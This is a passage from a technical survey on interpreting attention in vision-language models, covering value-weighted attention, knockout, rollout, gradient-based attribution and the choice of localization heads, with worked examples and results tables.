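$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value and $W^O$ is the head's part of the matrix that converts its output back to the model's full vector length. Leaving out $W^O$ would give the wrong lengths, because this matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others.

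Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In one head, the length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two equally weighted vectors could differ 13-fold. For the separator marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be short where its weight was large. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The marker's large weights therefore added little, as the no-op explanation predicts.

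Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller. In a map where objects draw on words, a column for "the" may therefore look more important than it is. Kobayashi and colleagues then tested a German-to-English translation model on sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. The corrected measure matched these pairs more accurately than the raw weights did. That task is similar to linking words with boxes, but the gain may not be the same for images.

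Applying the correction to a VLM takes some extra code, because the software returns the weights but not the transformed values. In models such as Qwen3-VL, several query heads share one set of values, but each has its own part of $W^O$, so an analyst has to compute $f(x)$ separately for each query head. Kang and colleagues used the same kind of measure on visual sinks in LLaVA and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens. Gemma-4's sinks have ordinary values, so the correction would rightly leave their weights large.

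The length of a contribution doesn't show its direction. If a row puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two boxes whose transformed values are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 1.5, but the two cancel out and the head adds nothing. A long contribution may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

There is a further reason not to read much into small differences between weights: different rows can give the same output. In the worked example with three boxes, the values were (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The original row comes first in this table, and all three rows give the same output, (3.46, 0.54):

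| Knife handle | Orange | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 0.865 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 0.730 | 0 | 0.270 |

An analyst would read the second row as a link to the orange and the third as a link to the plate, but the rest of the model would receive exactly the same vector. Different weights can always produce the same output when an attention row has more than $d+1$ entries, where $d$ is the length of the value vectors, because the $d$ components of the output and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 impose only $d+1$ constraints. LLaVA-1.5-7B's value vectors have 128 components and its rows include 576 image tokens, so for every full row, infinitely many other sets of weights would give the same output.

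### Tokens that hold more than their own content

By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "knife" no longer represents only that word. Suppose that in each layer 95% of a token's vector comes from its own previous state and 5% from other tokens. After 32 layers, $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of the original is left. If the other 81% comes in small portions from hundreds of tokens, the word is still the largest single source. Real layers don't mix in fixed proportions, but the example shows why being the largest source of a vector is easy to confuse with supplying most of it.

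A token is identifiable if its vector in a later layer is enough to determine which input token it started as. A small network trained to do this might recognize "knife" in the example, even though four fifths of the vector came from elsewhere. Identifiability therefore justifies keeping the token's label on a row or column, but it doesn't show that a weight on that column retrieves only the labeled content.

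The amount of mixing depends on the model's design. In a decoder where the image comes before the question, image tokens can't take in any of the question. In the small VLM from the knife example, the box around the handle may contain information from the word "knife" after one exchange between the streams. When "knife" later attends to that box, it may retrieve some of its own text information rather than anything visual.

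Ordinary image tokens seem to stay fairly local. Luo and colleagues found that, near the end of the image encoder, a token that isn't a sink is linked mainly to its neighbors, while the attention on a sink comes from across the object or the background. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had InternVL2-76B describe photos and examined the words for 231 objects that the model could no longer name without direct access to the image. In the middle layers, attention from these words peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases.

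Image tokens outside the object can also carry useful information. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in a photo. For LLaVA models, they disabled many subsets of image tokens and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token contributes to the correct answer. Only some of the object's tokens mattered, along with a few in the background. The background finding comes from inspecting example maps. Kim and colleagues do not settle its cause, but one explanation they offer is that the image encoder stores information about the whole image in such tokens.

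In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention weight and its estimated contribution had a correlation of 0.70. Attention therefore accounts for about half of the variation in contribution ($0.70^2 = 0.49$), and many tokens with high weights contributed little. For whole heads, attention to the image had no significant correlation with contribution. Some heads in the model's early layers attended strongly to the image but hardly affected the answer.

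Reading attention only from the first layers would avoid most of the mixing, but in Aflalo and colleagues' test, attention in those layers did not yet match objects well. Methods such as attention rollout and gradient relevance are meant to trace information in later layers back to the input.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen entries of a map and measures how the output changes. The code adds $-\infty$ to their scores before softmax, exactly as the causal mask does, and the other weights in the row grow to make up the difference. If the blocked entries held a total weight of $B$, every remaining weight $a_j$ becomes

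$$a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1 - B}$$

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining VLM outputs word by word, also divides by $1 - B$ when estimating knockout effects.

Suppose the position that produces the answer has the weights below, and the analyst blocks the handle's box:

| Key token | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| question word "knife" | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.714 |
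| knife handle | (4, 0) | 0.30 | 0 |
| rest of the image | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| Head's output | | (1.70, 0.90) | (0.71, 1.29) |

The first component falls because the handle is blocked. The second rises from 0.90 to 1.29, although the handle never contributed to it, because the other two tokens now have larger weights. Either effect could change the answer. If the blocked entries had held 90% of the row's weight, the remaining weights would have grown tenfold.

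Kim and colleagues avoid the extreme values by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. They also found that disabling one head at a time reveals little, because many heads contribute to the effect and can compensate for one another. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

### Indirect routes from the image to the answer

In Abhinandan and colleagues' test, blocking the answer position's attention to the image left accuracy unchanged, probably because the information reached that position through other text tokens. Kaduri and colleagues tested this route by asking InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photos. They used another language model to compare the objects named with and without an attention knockout. They then computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they share nothing. Because this comparison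 is noisy, even harmless knockouts scored only about 0.8.

When the words of the description couldn't attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. The description still included the main objects but left out details such as a bagel or a smartphone. When the prompt's text tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0, and the output was an apology for being unable to see or describe images. The apology makes this result hard to interpret, because it may mean that the details have to pass through the prompt, or only that the model could no longer detect an image.

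The text tokens held the gist of the image. Kaduri and colleagues kept the vectors for "describe the image", removed all the image tokens and asked new yes/no questions, on which guessing would score 50%. Accuracy averaged 61.0%, compared with 84.8% for the full model. It was 73.5% on questions about the type of scene, but 56.7% on whether a particular object was present.

Kim and colleagues found that image information went mainly to the role label "ASSISTANT" and the final colon, rather than to the words of the question. They used 200 photos whose main object LLaVA-1.5-7B had named correctly. Blocking the label or the colon had a large effect, while blocking the question words had little. When the image information could reach only pieces of the label and the colon, the model kept 97.7% of the score that its most important heads produced for the correct answer. An analyst who reads only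 the row for "object" in a question about a photo's main object would miss most of the transfer.

The two findings may be compatible. Kaduri and colleagues count 60 tokens for a three-word request, so their text tokens presumably include chat formatting such as role labels.

### The route a model uses and the route it could use

The route also depends on the task, as Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, showed with a different kind of test. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different correct answers. They then copied the vectors of the question tokens from the second run into the first, in every layer. If the answer switches to the one for the second image, the model was taking its visual information from the question tokens. If it doesn't, the information came directly from the image tokens.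 These are the results on photos, together with those of two knockouts:

| Task | Answers that follow the copied question tokens | Accuracy change when the answer position can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when question tokens can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Position relative to another object | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
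| Position in the photo | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The two kinds of test seem to disagree about object naming. The copying test shows that the answer normally comes directly from the image tokens, yet blocking that route does not hurt performance. Salazar and colleagues explain this as a fallback. When they replaced the photo with random noise and supplied the question tokens from the original run, the model still named the object correctly 81.9% of the time. The question tokens already contained the information, but the model didn't rely on it while the image was available.

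A knockout shows whether a model can work without a particular route, while copying vectors shows which route it normally uses. The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming relied much more on the question tokens, although accuracy hardly changed.

These results suggest that a decoder asked whether the knife is in the top part of the photo would probably pass the information through the question. The link from the answer to the knife's cells would then likely be weak even if the model had located the knife correctly, so the analyst should also read the rows of the question words and the role label.

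### When step-by-step answers need the image

Models that write out their reasoning can also draw on what they have already written. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the image at different points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers. When the model answered a counting question immediately, blocking attention from the answer to the image had no observed effect, as long as the question had been able to attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking attention to the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy on 50 artificial scenes by 24 or 28 points, depending on technical settings.

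The drop in accuracy depended on what the model had already written. In another test, the model first learned which quarter of a scene contained a certain object and then had to count the objects of one color there. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first color it needed lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it after the necessary colors were in the text did not lower accuracy. Replacing the image's stored keys and values with those of a recolored scene just before the colors appeared also moved answers toward the new scene's count, but doing so afterward had no observed effect. The later interventions also came further into the answer, so the model may simply have settled on a count by then.

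The visible text doesn't determine how much a model still depends on the image. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer, with the question tokens either able or unable to attend to the image, and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question tokens had been able to attend to it, and from 80% to 66% when they had not. The losses differ by 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15).

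A loss of zero does not prove that the image is unused, because other routes may compensate and individual answers can change in both directions. Small samples add uncertainty. Even if none of 100 answers changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 3.6% at the 95% confidence level.

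## Combining maps across layers

The attention map of one layer shows which tokens each token drew on in that layer, after the layers below had already mixed information between tokens. In the small VLM from the knife example, "knife" might draw on the handle's box in one layer, and the front marker, which produces the answer, might draw on "knife" in a later one. Neither map shows the whole route from the handle to the answer. Several methods combine the layers into one map, but each relies on assumptions about what a weight means, and some produce scores that no longer measure how much a word draws on a box.

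### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest method combines the maps from all heads and layers with equal weight. Hutchinson and colleagues, who study how VLMs read charts, combine the attention from each answer token to the visual tokens across all heads and layers of the language model, then project the result onto the image encoder's patch grid. The method is fast and needs no gradients. They checked the maps with a deletion test, which hides the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measures how the model's output changes. They report that the test showed the maps to be causally faithful to the model's behavior. This supports the heatmap as a whole, but it can't show which layer or head passed the information on.

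A plain average favors whatever is common to many maps. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention maps, one per head. If a single head links "knife" to the handle with a weight of 0.80 and the others ignore the handle, the handle's average is 0.80/1,024, or about 0.0008. A sink that gets only 0.02 in every map still averages 0.02, so it appears about 26 times as bright as the handle.

In real models, an averaged map can still highlight the right object if enough heads attend to it. In the example images of *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the average over all heads concentrates on the object that a phrase refers to. An average over only 20 heads, chosen for retrieving visual information, keeps this focus. An average over all the other heads mostly loses it, so those heads added little except noise.

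An entry in the averaged map can still be read as a link from one word to one box. It is the mean share of attention that the word's position gave directly to the box. Like the individual maps, the averaged map leaves out indirect routes through other tokens.

### Attention rollout

Rollout follows those routes by multiplying the maps instead of averaging them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the fact that a layer adds its attention output to a token's existing vector rather than replacing it. This is called a residual connection. To represent it, they add the identity matrix $I$, in which every token draws only on itself, to the layer's head-averaged attention map $W$. They halve the sum so that each row again adds up to 1, and then multiply the layers together:

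$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W^{(\ell)} + I\right), \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Multiplying the attention weights along a route through the layers gives the share of information that traveled along it. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together adds up these shares over all the routes between two tokens.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the word "knife", the handle's box and a plate's box. In both layers, "knife" puts 0.8 of its attention on the handle and 0.2 on the plate, and each box attends only to itself. With the tokens in that order, the row for "knife" becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after the identity is added, and the boxes' rows stay at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rollout row for "knife" is

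$$0.5\,(0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1) + 0.4\,(0,\ 1,\ 0) + 0.1\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.25,\ 0.60,\ 0.15)$$

The handle gets four times as much as the plate, which matches the raw weights.

Now suppose the plate is a sink in the first layer, where all three tokens put 0.9 of their attention on it and 0.1 on the handle. The second layer stays the same:

| Token that "knife" draws on in layer 2 | Share | That token's row after layer 1 | Added to handle | Added to plate |
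|---|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" itself | 0.5 | (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| handle | 0.4 | (0, 0.55, 0.45) | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| plate | 0.1 | (0, 0.05, 0.95) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The plate now gets twice as much weight as the handle, even though "knife" puts 0.8 of its attention on the handle in the second layer. Of the plate's 0.500, 0.180 came through the handle, because rollout treats the handle's attention to the plate as information transferred from the plate to the handle. If the plate's value vector is close to zero, as with many sinks, almost none of that information was transferred. Averaging the two raw maps would give 0.45 to the handle and 0.55 to the plate, so multiplying the layers produces a larger error than averaging in this case.

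More layers can also make the map independent of the word. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, at least two tokens draw on entirely different sources, and when it is 0, all the rows are the same. In the example, the sink lowers $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.5. The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients, so ten layers with such a sink would reduce $\kappa$ to at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. "Knife" and "orange" would then have nearly the same heatmap. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements.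 They did not test VLMs, but comparing the rollout rows of several nouns is an easy way to check for the problem.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes that half of every token's vector comes from its own previous state in every layer. Over 32 layers, the share of a token's original vector that stays in place therefore shrinks to $0.5^{32}$, less than a billionth. In the earlier mixing example, where a token kept 95% of its vector in each layer, that share was 19%. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the matrices that process a head's output, and the feed-forward part of each layer.

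In Abnar and Zuidema's test, rollout nevertheless did much better than raw attention. They trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced the input words one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. In the first layer, where little mixing has happened, it was 0.32 for rollout and 0.69 for raw attention. On a sentiment task with a different model, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and neither did well (0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer).

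"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposes attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from one token to another. A route's contribution is limited by its smallest weight instead of being the product of all its weights. Flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer (0.70), but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is of little use for models with hundreds of visual tokens.

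All these tests used models without a causal mask. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so any route that reaches it ends there. Suppose every other token gives it 20% of its attention in each layer. Rollout halves this to 10%, and after 32 layers only $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%, of a row's weight is left for the rest of the input. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative VLM and found large artifacts on the last two image patches, which it suggests the causal mask may have caused.

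A much shorter product avoids some of these problems. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study models that write out their reasoning before answering. They multiply the attention from the answer to the reasoning text by the attention from the reasoning text to the image, which maps the image regions whose information reached the answer through the reasoning. But both factors come from the same head and layer. Within a layer, the answer tokens can only attend to the reasoning tokens as they were before that layer, so the product approximates a route rather than tracing an actual one.

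A rollout entry estimates the share of a word's final vector that came from a box by any route, including routes through other words and boxes. The link between the word and the box therefore may not appear in any single head or layer. Each row still sums to 1, so an analyst can compare boxes within a row.

### From a visual token back to pixels

Rollout is also useful inside the image encoder, which has no causal mask, for finding which part of the photo a visual token represents. Yang and colleagues used it this way for Gemma 3 to learn what the language model's internal features respond to. A feature that is active on visual token 140, for example, is hard to interpret without seeing what that token contains.

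One method uses only the last few layers of the encoder. In each layer, it keeps the heads with the lowest entropy, which are the most focused, averages their maps, adds the identity matrix and rescales the rows. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together, pools the patches in blocks, arranges the result in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. Each token's row becomes a heatmap over the image. Computing maps for 28,000 images took about two hours on one H100 GPU.

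Their printed formula puts the earliest layer on the left of the product, while Abnar and Zuidema put the latest layer there. The order changes the result. With queries in the rows, the latest layer has to be on the left to trace a token back to the input, so the order is worth checking before reusing the formula.

Yang and colleagues report that the maps "sometimes fail to localize relevant regions". Attention sinks could be one reason. *CAR* (2026) shows how sinks grow across the layers of a different encoder, the one in InternVL3.5-8B. For one image, the encoder's summary token received 3% of the attention at layer 10, 19% at layer 12 and 36% at layer 23, while the share going to the top 1% of patches rose from 4% to 8% to 25%. If Gemma 3's encoder behaves similarly, its last layers are a poor choice. Selecting heads by low entropy doesn't help, because a head that puts all its attention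 on one sink has the lowest possible entropy.

An analyst can link such a map to a question word by combining each token's rollout row with the word's weight on that token, as with a resampler.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Averaging and rollout both ignore which answer the model gave. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the answer in through gradients. The gradient of an attention weight says how much the answer's score $y$ would rise if that weight grew slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero and average over the heads:

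$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

Suppose two heads link "knife" to the handle with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and gradients of 0.5 and −1. The products are 0.40 and −0.30, so their average is 0.20 if negative products are clipped to zero and 0.05 if they aren't. Clipping prevents evidence against the answer in one head from canceling evidence for it in another. Without clipping, two negative entries from different layers would also multiply to a positive one in the later steps, making opposing evidence look like support. The drawback is that clipping removes opposing evidence from the map. If the model answers "yes" to the knife question, a box that supports "no" may look unimportant.

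The method was designed with two-stream models like LXMERT in mind, so it fits the small VLM well. It keeps four tables of relevance scores, one for each pairing of words ($w$) and boxes ($b$). At the start, $R^{ww}$ and $R^{bb}$ are identity matrices, since each token contains only itself, and $R^{wb}$ and $R^{bw}$ are zero. When words attend to words, the rules are

$$R^{ww} \leftarrow R^{ww} + \bar{A}R^{ww}, \qquad R^{wb} \leftarrow R^{wb} + \bar{A}R^{wb}$$

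The second rule passes on what a word has already taken from the boxes. When words attend to boxes, the rules become

$$R^{wb} \leftarrow R^{wb} + (\bar{R}^{ww})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{bb}, \qquad R^{ww} \leftarrow R^{ww} + \bar{A}R^{bw}$$

Swapping $w$ and $b$ gives the rules for the other direction. The bars on $R$ mean the table has been rescaled. Gradients tend to make the accumulated scores tiny compared with the 1s of the identity matrix, so the method removes the identity, scales each row to sum to 1 and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it gathered from other tokens.

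If no mixing has happened before the first cross-attention layer, the entry for "knife" and the handle is the 0.20 from above. Suppose the front marker then attends to "knife" in a self-attention layer, with an $\bar{A}$ of 0.5. The second rule adds $0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10$ to the entry for the marker and the handle. This 0.10 represents the marker's indirect link to the handle through "knife", which no single map contained. Chefer and colleagues use the marker's row to explain the answer.

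They tested the method on 10,000 questions from a VQA dataset by removing tokens, starting with the most relevant, and measuring accuracy as they went. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. Accuracy never drops to zero, because a model can often guess from the image alone or the question alone.

| Model and tokens removed | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
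|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | 54.2 | 57.2 | 51.1 |
| LXMERT, text | 32.6 | 39.3 | 21.6 |
| VisualBERT, image | 50.9 | 58.4 | 49.9 |
| VisualBERT, text | 36.5 | 40.8 | 31.7 |

Rollout did worse than the last layer's raw attention in all four cases, the reverse of Abnar and Zuidema's result. The gradient-weighted method was the best of the three throughout, beating raw attention by 5 to 11 points for text but only 1 to 3 points for images. In a similar test on VQA questions, Wahba and colleagues found that the method beat raw attention in only three of six decoders.

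Some later work keeps the gradient weighting but adds the layers' maps instead of multiplying them. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) tried both on questions about charts and preferred the sum because it "captured more interesting artifacts". This is a judgment about how the maps look, so it doesn't establish which version is more faithful. The sum also omits the indirect routes that the product was meant to capture.

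A score from this method measures how much a box supports one answer. The entry for "knife" and the handle still links a word to a box, but it isn't a share of attention, and its row doesn't sum to 1. The entry would also change if the analyst computed it for the answer "no" instead of "yes".

### Scoring image tokens against a word

The Token Activation Map (TAM) doesn't use attention weights, so it works with fast attention code such as FlashAttention. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each visual token's vector at the end of the language model with the vector the model uses to score a given word as output. If $f_j$ is the final vector of visual token $j$ and $u$ is the output vector for "fork", the token's score is $\max(0, f_j \cdot u)$. A cell is bright if its vector would make the model output "fork".

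Words that appeared earlier tend to leave traces in the map. In one example, the map for "fork" also lights up on the plate, which the text had already mentioned. TAM therefore averages the maps of the earlier words, weighted by how strongly each is related to the current one, and subtracts as much of this average as fits best. Suppose the map for "fork" has 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the map of the earlier words has 1 and 5. The best-fitting factor is

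$$s = \frac{4 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 5}{1^2 + 5^2} = 0.73$$

Subtracting 0.73 times the second map leaves 3.27 on the fork and −0.65 on the plate. The method sets the negative value to zero, and a final filter removes isolated bright cells. Because the subtraction treats shared activation as interference, it can also delete a region that both words depend on.

In a causal decoder, visual tokens that come before the question don't depend on it, so before the subtraction, TAM's map for "knife" is the same whatever the question is about. The map shows where the image vectors resemble the word. It doesn't show that the word's position took information from a box, because the calculation doesn't depend on what that position attended to.

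Li and colleagues evaluated TAM by how well its maps overlap with the outlines of named objects, which measures plausibility. They argue that hiding parts of an image changes the text a model generates and makes faithfulness tests invalid. Gong and colleagues ran such tests anyway, using the likelihood of the model's original output, with 100 for the full photo and 0 for a blank one. Both groups used captioned photos from the COCO dataset, but with different versions of Qwen:

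| Method | Overlap with named object | Likelihood after deleting the top 30% of pixels (lower is better) | Likelihood with only the top 30% shown (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2% | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Rollout | 5.7% | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| TAM | 27.4% | 73.3 | 45.2 |

TAM has by far the best overlap with objects, but deleting the regions it marks lowers the model's performance no more than deleting those marked by raw attention. Deleting the regions marked by rollout lowers performance the most, even though rollout has the worst overlap. TAM does best when the model is given only the marked regions, so its maps contain some, but not all, of the useful evidence. When only the top 5% of pixels are deleted, the three methods are within a point of one another, so the choice of method makes hardly any difference in this test for the few brightest cells, which are what a person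 usually looks at.

### Gradients in place of weights

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attention map's layout but replaces each weight with its gradient. For every word the model generates, it applies the model's output layer to the vector at the current position after each layer, which gives a provisional score for the word at that layer. It then computes how this score would change with each attention weight from that position to the image in the same layer.

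The worked example from the first section shows what this replaces. The handle, orange and plate had the values (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Suppose the word's score rises by 1 for each unit of the first component of the head's output and doesn't depend on the second. The gradient for a box is then just the first component of its value:

| Box | Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
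| knife handle | 0.844 | 4 | 3.38 |
| orange | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |
| plate | 0.042 | 2 | 0.08 |

A sink with a value close to zero gets a gradient close to zero, however large its weight, so the method removes such sinks without needing to identify them. But the plate scores half as much as the handle, even though the head hardly attended to the plate, because the gradient measures what a box would contribute if the head attended to it more. Chefer and colleagues' product of weight and gradient, in the last column, more closely reflects what the head used.

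DEX-AR then adds up the gradient maps of all heads and layers. A head's weight in this sum is its largest gradient on the image minus its largest gradient on the text, or zero if the text's is larger. Bousselham and colleagues use the largest value because an average would favor big objects, such as the sky, over small ones, such as a tennis ball. They weight the words of an answer in the same way, so that "the" and "is" count for little in the heatmap for the whole answer. On artificial answers such as "I see a dog as well as a chair", word weighting alone raised the share of the map's total on the right objects from 45% to 92.5%, and adding head weighting raised it to 95%.

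On photos with outlined objects, DEX-AR's maps for LLaVA-1.5 overlapped the objects by 36.3%, compared with 19.1% for raw attention, 19.6% for rollout and 21.0% for Chefer and colleagues' method. For PaliGemma, the gain over raw attention was only about 3 points. In a VQA test that hid image regions, DEX-AR and Chefer and colleagues' method both scored 0.93 on LLaVA-1.5, and raw attention scored 0.88 (higher is better). DEX-AR took 0.71 seconds per image, compared with 6.2 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

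A DEX-AR score measures how sensitive a generated word is to an image cell, not how much the word drew from that cell. It covers only direct attention from the current position to the image. If the model answers "yes" using image information already stored at the positions of the question words, the gradients on the text may be larger than those on the image in every head. In that case, all the weights are zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the answer depended on the photo.

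## Choosing the heads that tie words to regions

Most heads contribute nothing to a given link between a word and a region, and combining them all obscures the few that do. Researchers can instead choose some heads first and examine only those. They have chosen heads by where their attention falls, by what the model can no longer do when they are removed, and by their estimated effect on a single word. These criteria often yield different heads.

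### Heads that find the right object

In their paper on visual grounding, Kang and colleagues looked for heads that locate the object a phrase refers to. They used RefCOCO, a dataset that pairs photos with phrases such as "third from right" and a box around the object each phrase refers to. They chose the heads using two properties of the last text token's attention row, without using the boxes.

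The first is the share of the row's weight that goes to the image. Most heads have a low share on average over 1,000 photos, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B only those with at least 0.24 qualify. The second is spatial entropy, which measures whether the attention forms one clump. The code marks every cell with more than the map's mean weight and groups the marked cells that touch, including diagonally. If clump $c$ contains a fraction $p_c$ of the marked cells, the spatial entropy is

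$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Twelve marked cells in one clump give an $H$ of 0, two clumps of six give 0.69, and twelve scattered cells give 2.48.

For each photo, Kang and colleagues list the ten qualifying heads with the lowest spatial entropy. They then rank all heads by how often each appears on these lists, and call the top few "localization heads". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranks first and head 13 of the same layer ranks second.

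Neither property depends on the phrase's content. A head that put nearly all its image attention on one sink would have a single marked cell and an $H$ of 0, so it could pass both tests. This makes the boxes and outlines a useful check afterward. In every model tested, the attention of higher-ranked heads also tended to overlap more with the right object (rank correlations above 0.7).

To locate an object, the method smooths the attention maps of the top three heads, adds them up and draws a box around the cells above a threshold. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. On RefCOCO's validation photos, the method was correct 86.5% of the time with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 87.2% with the 13B model. Shikra, a VLM trained to write box coordinates, scored 87.0% and 87.8% at the same two sizes. The best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%.

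More heads don't help for long. In a related task scored by overlap with the object's outline, the average over ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. The choice of heads matters far more, as these results for LLaVA-1.5-13B show:

| Heads chosen by | Same heads for every photo | New choice for each photo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the image | 23.9% | 23.7% |
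| Spatial entropy | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Both | 87.2% | 67.4% |

Choosing the tidiest maps separately for each photo lowers the score by 20 points, because attention can cluster tightly in the wrong place. An analyst who browses heads until one shows the knife clearly is choosing maps in a similar way. Heads that have worked on many other photos are a safer choice.

A localization head can also show where a model is uncertain. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to find the third banana from the right, one such head attended to both the third and the fourth.

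### Layers scored against evidence boxes

Liu and colleagues, whose evidence labels came up in the matching of cells to boxes, choose whole layers instead. Their layer profiling averages the heads of each layer and scores the resulting map by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random evidence cell has a larger weight than a random other cell. Take an invented grid of nine cells, with the two evidence cells in bold:

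| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Center | 0.04 | **0.20** | **0.10** |
| Bottom | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Pairing each of the two evidence cells with each of the seven other cells gives 14 pairs. Both evidence cells have larger weights than six of the seven, all but the one in the top right corner. The evidence cell therefore has the larger weight in 12 of the 14 pairs, and the AUROC is 12/14, or 0.86. A map unrelated to the evidence would average 0.5.

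AUROC depends only on the order of the weights. If the corner cell took 90% of the attention and the others shrank in proportion, the AUROC would still be 0.86, although the heatmap would show a single bright spot in the wrong place. AUROC also doesn't measure how much of the row's weight went to the image.

Profiling keeps the best-scoring 10% of layers, and about 100 annotated examples are enough for a stable choice. These are the AUROC scores in percent on four sets of questions about text in documents and photos:

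| Layers used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 59.4 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| All | 68.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| Second half | 79.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| Best 10% by profiling | 85.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 |

Using the later layers, a common rule of thumb, captures much of the gain in the smaller Qwen model but less than a third of it in Gemma. A profile averages all the heads in a layer, so it can hide a single good head among 32 poor ones. Attention in the selected layers often falls on the evidence even when the answer is wrong, so a high AUROC does not indicate a correct answer.

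### Heads the model can't do without

Neither method so far tests whether the model uses the heads it selects. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* does, although it also starts from where heads look. It has a VLM write the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase describes, and scores each head $h$ by

$$\Theta_h = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s}\sum_{j \in B_s} a_h(t,j)$$

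Here $S$ is a set of 200 examples. For each example $s$, $Q_s$ contains the tokens the model generates and $B_s$ contains the visual tokens that touch the annotated box. The attention weight from $t$ to $j$ in head $h$ is $a_h(t,j)$. The score is the average share of the output tokens' attention that falls on the correct object.

The paper compared eight versions of this score by masking the 20 highest-ranked heads, which means setting their outputs to zero, and measuring how far accuracy fell. It calls the heads selected by the version above visual retrieval heads. They make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads. Here is the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO:

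| Model | Unchanged | 20 random heads masked | 5 retrieval heads masked | 10 masked | 20 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 79.3% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
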